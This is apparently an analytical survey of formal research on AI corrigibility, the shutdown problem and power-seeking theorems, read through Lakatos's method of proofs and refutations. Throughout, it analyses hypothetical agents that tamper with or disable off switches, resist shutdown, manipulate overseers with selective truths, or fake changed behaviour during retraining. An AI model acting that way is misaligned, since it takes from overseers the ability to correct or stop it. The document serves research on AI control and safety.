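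In the other failure, the agent watches a coin toss that is worth 10 under U_N if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average over unpressed cases is 10. The correction gives the agent 10 for tails as well, so it builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its button might get the same effect by committing to do something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that the programmers press the button.

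The theorem about not sacrificing anything to influence the button is still true, but the coin example refutes the idea behind it, that equal payoffs remove every incentive to tamper. None of these researchers uses Lakatos's terms, but this looks like a global counterexample that exposes a hidden lemma, namely that tampering with the button cannot change how good the unpressed cases look. The authors suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, but left that to others and concluded that nobody had a solution.

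### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to give a robot a positive reason to accept shutdown. The robot maximises the human's utility but does not know exactly what that utility is. It can take a planned action without asking (which amounts to disabling the switch), propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

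Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A human who always judges correctly will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. This example illustrates the paper's main theorem. If the human approves exactly the actions that are good for her, the robot never does better by disabling the switch, and it does strictly worse if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

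People make mistakes, however. If the human chooses wrongly at rate e, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e, so the robot does better to act on its own once e exceeds one third. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. Raise the probability of +10 to 0.99, and acting is worth 9.7 while waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it disables the switch once the human errs about 2 percent of the time. A robot with no doubt at all waits only for a human who is never wrong. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the incentive to wait exactly:

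Δ = σ²S − |μ|C

C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and S measures how strongly her approval depends on the action's value. Δ rises with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement. Designers cannot simply make the robot more uncertain, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other kinds of belief and human error, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

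Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the 2015 paper as using "corrigible" for agents that allow themselves to be switched off. That behaviour is only part of one of the paper's four requirements, and the reason for it has also changed. Their robot accepts shutdown because it learns something from the human's choice. When it would learn too little, it disables the switch, and they think it should. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. That is sensible for toddlers, but the 2015 paper was concerned with a system that wrongly treats its programmers much as the car treats the toddler.

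Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty about goals and thought it inadequate. They imagined an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, which doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants will do this better. It wants to find out, but it still resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. The off-switch theorem does not apply to this agent because the correct answer is not among the possibilities it is considering. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists uncertainty alongside indifference and "ignorance", in which agents behave as if they were certain not to be shut down. It also notes a debate over whether a robot's freedom to overrule the people it is learning from is a feature or a bug.

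### What the off-switch theorem takes for granted

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) made the case for calling it a bug. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general model from which the off-switch game comes. In Carey's game, an action is worth 2 to the human if a certain fact is false and −50 if it is true, and each is equally likely. The robot is supposed to learn the fact from the human's instructions. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the robot values the action at 54 when the fact is true. In 5 percent of games, the fact is true and the sign is wrong. In those games the human tells the robot to shut down, but it goes ahead because the surer it is that the fact is true, the better the action looks. Averaged over all games, these losses come to 2.5 per game. The human can't gain more than 2 in any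 game, so she expects to lose however she plays.

Hard-wiring the robot to obey shutdown commands raises the human's expected result to 0.9, but the loss returns if the robot can bypass the point where it would receive the command. Carey also tried a simple form of utility indifference. It worked if avoiding the button left the robot slightly worse off, but failed if avoiding it brought a small gain, for instance because the robot could use the button's parts for something else. Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the robot's prior beliefs and reward function being entirely correct. This restores the purpose of the 2015 paper, since people want an off switch in case the rest of the design turns out to be faulty.

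A further assumption concerns what the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark in a footnote that a robot may lack some fact that the human has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, looked at the reverse. In their example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

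| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages 2. This gives the pair an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the results are 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. So an assistant that shares the human's goals exactly, and works for a human who reasons perfectly, runs code without asking her half the time.

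The off-switch theorem and this result both assume a rational human, but they define "rational" differently, so the result only appears to refute the theorem. In the 2016 theorem, a rational human approves an action exactly when it is good for her, which requires her to know how good it is. For Garber and colleagues, a rational human does the best she can with what she has seen, which is closer to ordinary usage. The assumption that she has this knowledge was hidden in the earlier definition of rationality, much as the cylinder's missing corners were hidden in the claim that every diagonal cuts a face in two.

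Like Lakatos's teacher, Garber and colleagues then identified what the original game had that theirs lacked and made it a condition. The assistant's observations are redundant if they add nothing to what the human has already observed about the situation. In that case, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait, whereas if the human's observations are redundant, some optimal pair has it never wait. Between these cases, the results can be counterintuitive. Giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount of it, can make the assistant wait less often. Their model keeps the original game's assumption that asking does not lower the payoff, which they credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with identifying. In the example with +10 and −20, waiting gains the robot 4, so it stops asking if a question lowers its payoff by more than that.

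Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the assumptions about how the robot learns. Suppose an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks any value between −10 and 90 is equally likely, so booking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice would refuse if the value were negative. This advantage is an instance of I. J. Good's (1967) theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Neth points out that the theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update by conditionalisation, the standard rule of probability theory. Some theories of rational choice let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcome, and such an agent may refuse free evidence because it could be misleading. Exact conditionalisation is also computationally intractable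 in general, so a real system could hardly be certain of doing it.

Neth argues against the proposal that designers should avoid building agents that follow the other theories, because many people care about worst cases and may want their assistants to care too. The point about conditionalisation seems weaker. An agent with any doubt about its own updating will face some decision in which it should refuse to learn, but that doesn't show that such decisions are common or that they involve an off switch.

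Neth's last objection, that Rob may mishear, needs no unusual theory. Suppose Rob mistakes Alice's yes for no, or her no for yes, at rate e. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41e. Once e passes about 1.2 percent, Rob does better to book without asking, so the switch fails even if Alice's judgement is perfect.

### Conditions on the human

By 2023 researchers were using "corrigibility" for several properties. Carey and Tom Everitt separated four of them in *Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms*, and Garber and colleagues list these as obedience, shutdown instructability, shutdown alignment and non-obstruction. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates shutdown instructability as three conditions. Obedience means the system ends up off if the human says "off". Vigilance means the human says "off" whenever the action looks worse to her than shutdown. Caution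 means shutting down at once does no harm on average. Carey and Everitt proved that the three together guarantee that the human is no worse off for having the system, and that a system can be beneficial without them.

Vigilance depends on the human and caution on the situation, so the same program can be shutdown instructable under an attentive supervisor and lose the property under an inattentive one. Soares and colleagues described a kind of agent, whereas shutdown instructability describes an agent together with its overseer. The definition includes the overseer because the proof of benefit fails without her, which makes shutdown instructability as clear a case of a proof-generated concept as the simple polyhedron.

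### Thornley's theorem and the training of neutral agents

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley cut the requirements to three. An agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. These no longer cover the agent's successors. Thornley proved three theorems to show that even these requirements are hard to meet.

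Thorstad sets out one of them in detail. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, which makes one less likely, or press it, which makes one more likely. The theorem rests on six assumptions:

- What the agent prefers does not depend on which other options are available.
- Its preferences run in order, so that if it likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
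- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- Moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only what follows.

The proof is short. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the shutdown button, it prevents a press, because doing so makes that outcome more likely and the agent has no objection to tampering in itself. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it presses the button. An agent with either preference therefore interferes, and Thornley adds in the abstract that it will often do so even when this requires a sacrifice.

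The theorem leaves one obvious way out, which is for the agent to have no preference. Thornley and several co-authors have been training agents to prefer one course of events to another only when both last equally long, so that being shut down early is neither better nor worse than being shut down late. Thorstad describes the most recent results, by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in small grid worlds. An agent moves from square to square collecting coins and can press a button that makes its run longer. The training pays less for coins when the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues score the agents on two measures, where Pr(l) is the chance that the agent's run has length l:

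Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (coins it expects to collect in a run of length l ÷ the most it could expect to collect in that length)

Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length. With two lengths, the maximum is 1. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Neutrality and Usefulness have unusual senses here. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers a hundred. An agent that picks between them at random, with equal odds, and then collects every coin available scores 1 for Neutrality and 1 for Usefulness. It averages 50.5 coins, while an agent that always chose the long run would average 100. The loss has no upper limit, because the long run can offer any number of coins. Thorstad compares the random agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, jailed or not, he'll be better off with the money,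 and forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They could hardly have used the everyday sense, because it ranks long runs above short ones, which is the preference they were trying to remove.

The word "neutral" raises a separate doubt, because this agent postpones its own shutdown half the time, which Thornley's second requirement seems to forbid. The defence is that choosing at random shows that the agent has no preference, and an agent with no preference won't give up anything to change the odds. That would protect people when the agent has to give something up to resist shutdown, but less so when it doesn't.

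### Nayebi's layered objectives

Nayebi tried to prove that one kind of agent cannot meet the five requirements of 2015 and that another kind can. The impossibility result concerns an agent that maximises a single stream of reward. Its world contains a shutdown action that gives zero reward from then on, some catastrophic states that give a positive reward, and a tampering action that fixes all later rewards at more than twice the highest genuine one. Nayebi shows that the agent tampers whenever it can, does not shut down while it can still get reward, and will pass through catastrophe to reach a large enough reward. Therefore, no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements in every world of this kind.

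This argument relies mostly on tampering. A designer could give the agent a reason to comply with a shutdown request by making reward negative after the request, but tampering would still yield more reward because Nayebi defines it that way. The result depends on the agent valuing tampered reward as it values real reward, which Omohundro meant to prevent by advising designers to write goals about the world.

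Nayebi's positive proposal uses five scores in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing the task. Each score has a weight large enough to stop those below from overriding it. Suppose the task score ranges from −10 to 10, the side-effects score takes one of two values 1 apart, and the weights are 50, 30, 25, 21 and 1. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, a difference of 100 after weighting. Honesty can make a difference of at most 50, side effects 21 and the task 20. Even if all three favoured acting, they would total 91, so the agent waits.

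This holds whatever the human knows and however badly she judges, so the counterexamples to the off-switch game do not apply to it. However, the agent waits because its designers reward waiting, so it would also ask a toddler for permission. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. If every action does harm and the human approves everything, a corrigible agent does harm every time. Adding Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution restores the guarantee of benefit.

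The truthfulness score rules out only false statements. Among the true, low-impact messages available, the agent picks the one that leads to the highest task score, given how the human will respond. If the task score is mistaken, the agent will choose the truths most likely to win approval for a bad plan. Most people would call that manipulation, which the original list forbade.

The definition of a working switch in Nayebi's paper also contains a slip. A switch works if pressing it leads to an "off" state, but the "off" states include every state that a press leads to, so a switch with cut wires counts as working. This is easy to fix, but the corrected score would penalise any change in whether the switch works. It would therefore penalise repairs as well as breakages, although under the 2015 list agents should make repairs.

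Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, which inherit the five scores. The chance of a violation then stays below a limit that depends on how accurately the system has learned the scores. Nayebi notes that without further measures, such as capping rewards, the proof works only if the agent values reward at the next step less than half as much as reward now, which makes it very short-sighted. Nayebi also shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, perhaps one that an attacker has altered, will ever violate corrigibility, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

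### Thorstad's redefinition

Thorstad instead wanted to know whether the theorems support some writers' argument that AI threatens human survival partly because people could not shut down a malfunctioning system. Thorstad's definition therefore requires the agent to shut down on request in circumstances where its actions would lead to existential catastrophe, not to try to prevent requests in those circumstances, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Thorstad also dropped the ban on seeking shutdown, since an agent about to cause a disaster might do well to ask someone to stop it. The ban was not in the original four-part list. Soares and colleagues added it for the button model, arguing that an agent without it might manipulate people into pressing the button. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) argues that this danger is not so serious. It goes further than Thorstad and proposes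 building systems with the goal of being shut down, so that one that escaped control would switch itself off.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something he has found on a walk than leave it, but he drops it when told to. In the same way, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. A request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes will also distinguish tampering with a shutdown button before such a request from tampering with it afterward. Thornley had argued that it would be hard to train agents to dislike tampering. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this dislike only if the agent would otherwise be willing to ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe, which nobody has shown.

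Carey's example of a sign error partly answers this, although it came years earlier. A shutdown request is evidence of danger only to an agent that measures danger correctly. The robot with the wrong sign understood its instructions and took them as a reason to continue. Respect for human wishes does not settle the matter either, because people want a shutdown button mainly in case they have failed to instil that respect. Thorstad can reasonably reply that this only shows failure to be possible, and that an argument about existential risk needs it to be likely. An engineer who wants a button that works even if the rest of the design is bad will worry about one plausible failure, but someone who claims that catastrophe is likely has to show how often such failures would happen.

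The new definition is also easier to meet, so it is harder to prove that meeting it is difficult. An agent that honours every shutdown request satisfies it, and so does one that honours only the requests that would avert the end of the world. The definition suits Thorstad's question about the risk argument, but it is less help to developers, who usually cannot tell in advance which requests are the critical ones.

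### Corrigibility as a disposition

Paul Christiano used the word more broadly in a 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*. He wanted an AI system that helps its users find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in effective control of it. This is a general disposition to keep people in charge, and shutting down is only one way to show it. A car with this disposition could refuse a toddler's request and obey the parents. Christiano also suggested that designers need not get corrigibility exactly right, because a roughly corrigible system will help them make it more corrigible.

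Nobody has proved that, and whether it holds depends on which part the designers get wrong. A system with poor judgement about when to interrupt its users could help them improve it. But a system with a mistaken idea of what it means to be in control, comparable to Carey's sign error, would help them in the wrong direction.

In *Formal (Faux) Corrigibility*, Max Harms (2024) tried to define something close to this broader notion mathematically. Roughly, the measure compares how well things turn out by a person's values when she acts on them with how well they would turn out, by the same values, if she had acted on different ones. The larger the gap, the more power she has, and a corrigible agent would try to increase that power. Harms put "Faux" in the title to warn that the formula is only an approximation. Unlike definitions built around a button, it accounts for the fact that a person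 whose choices make no difference is not in control, even if she can reach the button.

### The four questions

Many of the differences between the definitions of corrigibility come from the researchers' different aims. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that met every requirement, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted an agent with a reason of its own to defer. Thornley wanted to show exactly where the difficulty lies, Nayebi wanted a guarantee, and Thorstad wanted to test an argument about existential risk. For example, a guarantee is easier to prove if the agent is directly rewarded for waiting, and a proof of difficulty is more impressive if the list of requirements is short.

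The counterexamples mostly refuted the intuitions behind the theorems. Nobody found a mistake in the proof about the off-switch game. The files, the wrong sign and the bad microphone all lie outside its assumptions, but they refute the more attractive claim that uncertainty about human preferences makes a machine accept correction. Some of the assumptions were explicit. "The Off-Switch Game" (2016) assumes "for now" that the robot's beliefs match the true probabilities, and names misspecified models as future work.

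Garber and colleagues come closest to lemma-incorporation, because they found their condition of redundant observations by comparing the theorem with its counterexample. Thorstad's restriction to catastrophic circumstances is more like exception-barring, since it comes from the argument being examined and not from a proof. Thornley's shorter list covers a part of the problem that decision theory can handle, and no counterexample prompted it.

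As for the extension, this is how much of the original four-part list each definition kept:

| Definition | Accepts correction | Does not manipulate or deceive | Repairs safety measures | Preserves people's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, button model | Shutdown only | Only about the button | No | Yes, for successors |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Shutdown, if the human judges well enough | No | No | Only while deferring pays |
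| Thornley | Shutdown only | Only about the button | No | No |
| Nayebi | Shutdown only | Bars lies but not selective truths | No | Yes, including successors |
| Thorstad | Shutdown, when catastrophe threatens | Only to prevent requests in those cases | No | No |

The flattering chatbot shows what Thornley's and Thorstad's definitions leave out. Suppose it shuts down whenever the company asks and never interferes with whether the company asks, but during retraining it pretends to have stopped flattering people so that the company will leave its goal alone. It is plainly incorrigible by the 2015 list. It can still satisfy both definitions, because the company wants to change the chatbot, not turn it off. Being able to turn it off doesn't solve the company's problem, since the company has to turn it on again to retrain it.

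## What happened to power-seeking when theorems were proved about it?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis was about "many" final goals but gave no way of counting them. Turner's *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proposed one. The last version of the paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), has four more authors, a different way of counting and a more careful claim. Both versions define a quantity called POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from the ordinary word.

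### How to calculate POWER

POWER is a measure of power in the sense of the ability to achieve goals in general. Money gives you power because it helps with so many goals. The POWER of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals.

The cleaning robot can serve as an example if we change its setup slightly. There is no caretaker now, so in the hall the robot chooses between switching itself off for good and going on to the corridor. It collects the reward of its current state at every time step, rather than only on arrival. Nobody knows its goal, so each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others.

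The robot may also give less weight to later rewards. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward one step away counts for γ times its value, a reward two steps away for γ² times, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a room that gives a reward of r at every step is worth r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = 10r.

1. For a reward function R, let V\*(s, γ) be the largest discounted total that the agent can get from state s. Average this over the possible reward functions. From the corridor, the robot goes to whichever room pays more, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3.

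2. This average grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. A room worth 10r at a discount rate of 0.9 is worth 100r at 0.99. Multiplying by 1 − γ cancels the growth and turns the total into an average per step.

3. The total still includes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. Subtract it. The remaining rewards start one step late, so divide by γ to make up for the delay.

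The result is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E stands for the average over reward functions. The corridor has a POWER of 2/3. The "off" state has a POWER of 1/2, the lowest possible here, because the robot has to take whatever "off" happens to pay. With three rooms the corridor's POWER would be 3/4, and with n rooms it would be n/(n + 1).

Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019, later revised) illustrates POWER with everyday examples. If one flatmate picks today's ice cream shop and the other picks where they live next year, the first has more POWER at a low discount rate and the second has more at a high one. A clown who steals millions gains POWER, then loses it by burning the money.

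The definition fits the ordinary idea of power less well where it assumes perfect play. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues discuss this example in an appendix to the 2021 paper and suggest measuring POWER by the best policy the agent knows about, though their theorems use the original definition.

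### What "most reward functions" means

In the 2019 version, rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, as in the robot example, and an action is favoured if it is more likely to be optimal. The 2021 version replaces this with a count of relabellings. Suppose a patient robot gets 10 for "off", 5 for the kitchen and 0 for the study. These three numbers can be assigned to the three states in six ways. "Off" gets the 10 in two of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four.

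A statement holds for "most" reward functions, in the paper's sense, if at least as many relabellings agree with it as disagree, whichever reward function you start from. The paper compares this to a vote. (The official definition is about probability distributions over reward functions, but a single reward function counts as one of those.)

This differs slightly from the ordinary meaning of "most". A tie is enough, although the paper also gives conditions under which the vote can't always be a tie. Every relabelling has one vote, however strange the goal it describes, though the paper notes in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice.

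### The theorems

The first main theorem is that states with more options have more POWER, where an option is a whole course of future visits to states. If swapping the labels of some states turns every option at state s′ into an option at state s, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward functions.

The second theorem is about what agents do. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a copy of the region another action leads to, and the agent can't get into either region any other way. Then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second, again for most reward functions.

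Both proofs depend on swapping rewards. Suppose the left of two doors leads to a passage and a room, and the right door leads to a passage and two rooms. Pair the two passages, and pair the left room with one of the right rooms. Now take any reward function that makes the left door strictly better, and swap the rewards within each pair. The right door now offers everything that made the left one better, so the right door is strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favors the left door has its own counterpart that favors the right. At least as many reward functions therefore favor the right door as the left, and the extra room can only increase the number that favor the right.

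This argument doesn't quite cover the off switch. A robot that switches itself off is in its final state from the next step, whereas one that stays on must first go through the corridor, so no relabelling turns one future into the other. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another theorem, about an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so that a few steps in the corridor make no difference. For most reward functions, such an agent ends up in the larger of two sets of final states or cycles. Since "off" is a single state with no way out, the agent tends to avoid it whenever there are other places to stay. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possible endings.

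### Counterexamples to the first claim

Turner's post at first claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Turner later explained that the claim was false and rested partly on a misreading of one of the paper's results. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah had pointed out the misreading.

In one counterexample, an agent chooses between a dead end and a path that leaves it a choice later. The dead end gives the same reward forever, while the path gives a mixture of several rewards. If most states have high rewards and a few have very low ones, a single random reward is usually better than a mixture, because the mixture is more likely to include a very low one. The dead end can then be best for most reward functions, even though it has less POWER.

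An appendix to the 2021 paper gives another counterexample. One move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal two times in three. The first state keeps an extra final outcome open, but going there is a detour for most goals.

In Lakatos's terms (an interpretation, not Turner's own description), these are global counterexamples, and the response was lemma-incorporation. The revised theorems require one set of options to contain a copy of the other, because the swapping proof depends on this. No similar condition appears in Omohundro or Bostrom, so it came from the proof, as the concept of a "simple" polyhedron did.

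The post had defended the assumption of independent rewards as a way to exclude silly cases, such as a world where only candy gives any reward and everyone therefore goes for the candy. Counting relabellings deals with that case without excluding it, because it also counts the worlds where only chocolate gives any reward. Turner could then drop the assumption, so the theorem applied more widely.

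Even the name changed for a while. The researcher Andrew Critch asked what was converging in "instrumental convergence", since optimal policies involve no limiting process. Turner switched to "robust instrumentality", but nobody else did, and he eventually switched back.

### Nine ways of being off

Suppose that a patient robot can end up in any of three "on" outcomes or one "off" outcome, with independent rewards from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so "off" is best one time in four. A more detailed description might split "off" into nine outcomes, one for each parking bay where the robot can switch itself off, each with its own reward. Nine of the twelve outcomes are now "off", so "off" is best three times in four. Changing only the list of outcomes has made the robot likely to choose shutdown, when before it was likely to avoid it.

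Thorstad's Dreamland counterexample exploits this by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by the second theorem the agent goes to Dreamland under most reward functions. Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems then face a dilemma. If they accept the result, designers can remove the danger by telling their machines about Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same, they give up the kind of counting used to show that agents avoid shutdown.

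One reply is that nine outcomes count as nine options only if the agent can choose among them. If somebody else picks the robot's parking bay at random, switching off is a single option with a random outcome. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward of nine bays beats the best of three "on" outcomes only about 14 percent of the time, so describing "off" in more detail makes it less attractive. This is a good answer to anyone who merely redescribes an ordinary shutdown, since a machine that is off makes no choices, but it doesn't help with Dreamland, where the agent does choose.

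Defenders could also accept that most reward functions favour Dreamland, but argue that in reality the outside world would always offer more states. But a program that counts up to a million digits has an enormous number of states, and it is hard to believe that a longer counter would make a machine stay in and count.

The remaining reply is that the agent wouldn't care which sheep it had reached. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, and it is surely right, but it means that relabellings which give every sheep a very different reward shouldn't count equally with more natural goals. The same question then arises about the "on" outcomes, because their number also matters only if the agent cares about the differences between them. We can't use the theorem to determine how many there are. Lakatos's pupils had a similar problem in deciding how many faces Kepler's urchin has.

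### Agents that aren't optimal

The 2021 theorems are about perfect maximisers, which trained systems rarely are. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the proof hardly used optimality and required only that swapping rewards would redirect the agent.

They call a decision-making procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some relabelling of its settings makes it favour B whenever it would have favoured A. The settings might be the reward function used in training. If n relabellings do this, and no two of them produce the same settings, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. For a Pac-Man that can end with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, n is 2, because whenever death by ghost has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the cherry's or the apple's keeps Pac-Man alive.

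Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea of retargetability to Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room whatever it is rewarded for, so it isn't retargetable towards the rest of the temple. An algorithm that explores better might stay in the first room for a key, but if you swap the rewards for keys and swords, it leaves to find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable. If so, the tendency to seek power should grow with ability.

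Dropping the requirement of optimality meant that the theorems also covered some unexpected cases. A program that picks its final outcome at random counts as retargetable, because it never favours the smaller set. So does a rule that sends Pac-Man to the ghost if a setting between 1 and 6 equals 1, and otherwise keeps him alive. Few people would have called either one a power-seeker. They resemble the political globe that turned out to satisfy Cauchy's proof. But nobody minds calling a globe a kind of polyhedron, whereas "seek" suggests that someone is looking for something.

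It also matters whether the settings concern actions or final outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and dies unless the first move is down. An agent that picks its first move only by the reward attached to that move favours a fatal move four times as often as the safe one. By the same theorem, most reward functions then lead to death. Turner and Tadepalli accept this, and say that their results are less worrying for agents that are retargetable over actions but not over final outcomes. Such agents are also less useful.

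In 2023 Turner added a warning to the original post, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it treated the reward function as the trained agent's goal. Rewards change a network's behaviour during training, but the network need not end up pursuing reward. The 2022 paper assumes less about this, but its conclusion still applies to real systems only if different rewards in training produce different goals, a step the paper labels speculation.

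### Which goals are likely?

Thorstad makes a related objection. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Relabelling swaps these values, which gives a man who would rather rob her. If you add blackmail and murder to the list of things Thorstad could do, most relabellings favour a crime, but this doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one. Thorstad calls relabellings "motivationally inert". They describe agents with other values, and whether an agent could easily have had those values depends on how it acquired its own.

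Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár had already tried to bring training into the theory in 2023. According to Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), they considered the set of goals compatible with an agent's training and argued that an agent that learns one of these goals will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. For example, a robot might be trained in houses that have no off switch. Its training would strongly constrain how it values kitchens and studies but not how it values being off, so two goals could assign the same values to the rooms and different values to being off.

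This is a better class of goals to count, because it leaves out the ones that training contradicts. Thorstad would presumably ask why the remaining goals should be equally likely. People brought up to be kind don't act at random when they first have the chance to commit a crime. But whether machines generalise that well also depends on training. Thorstad is confident that a superintelligent system would learn to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity, but he hasn't proved this, and the view he criticises is also unproved. As Clark notes, Krakovna and Kramár's result comes from analysis, not experiment.

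In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what follows if an agent's desires are random. Clark reports that he found slight biases but no guarantees. The agent is more likely than not to preserve its desires and to make choices that leave it more choices later. But Gallow concluded that "we should not give better than even odds" to the agent promoting its own survival.

This sounds inconsistent, since Turner's agents stay alive to keep their options open. Much may depend on how we describe death. In Pac-Man, death is a single screen, but an agent with desires about the whole world can care about what happens after it dies, and the world could then go in as many ways as if it had lived. Thorstad takes Gallow's lesson to be that you can't derive a dangerous kind of power-seeking from ignorance alone, without assumptions about what the agent is like.

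### When can you rank options by power?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees with part of this but thinks there is some truth in the original idea. In his framework, which does not use discounted rewards, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. At each point, it can still bring about a certain set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

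The agent's goals are random in a weak sense: no outcome is favoured in advance, no goal is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Power is *weakly* convergent if an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. The answer depends on what it means for position A to be more powerful than position B:

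| A is more powerful than B if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Strict |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and every slight variation on it | Absolute |
| A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and others | Weak |
| A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and every slight variation on it | Strict |

The definitions in the top two rows don't use relabelling, so Dreamland does not undermine them. They also give a simpler argument for survival than the theorems about MDPs do. A dead agent gets one lottery, and a living agent could usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so staying alive adds options without removing any.

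Gallow had complained that if power just means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then of course it is useful. Tarsney admits that the results are elementary, but replies that they still imply something about behaviour, since an agent may give something up or take a risk to get into a more powerful position. The larger difficulty is that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither position's lotteries include all of the other's.

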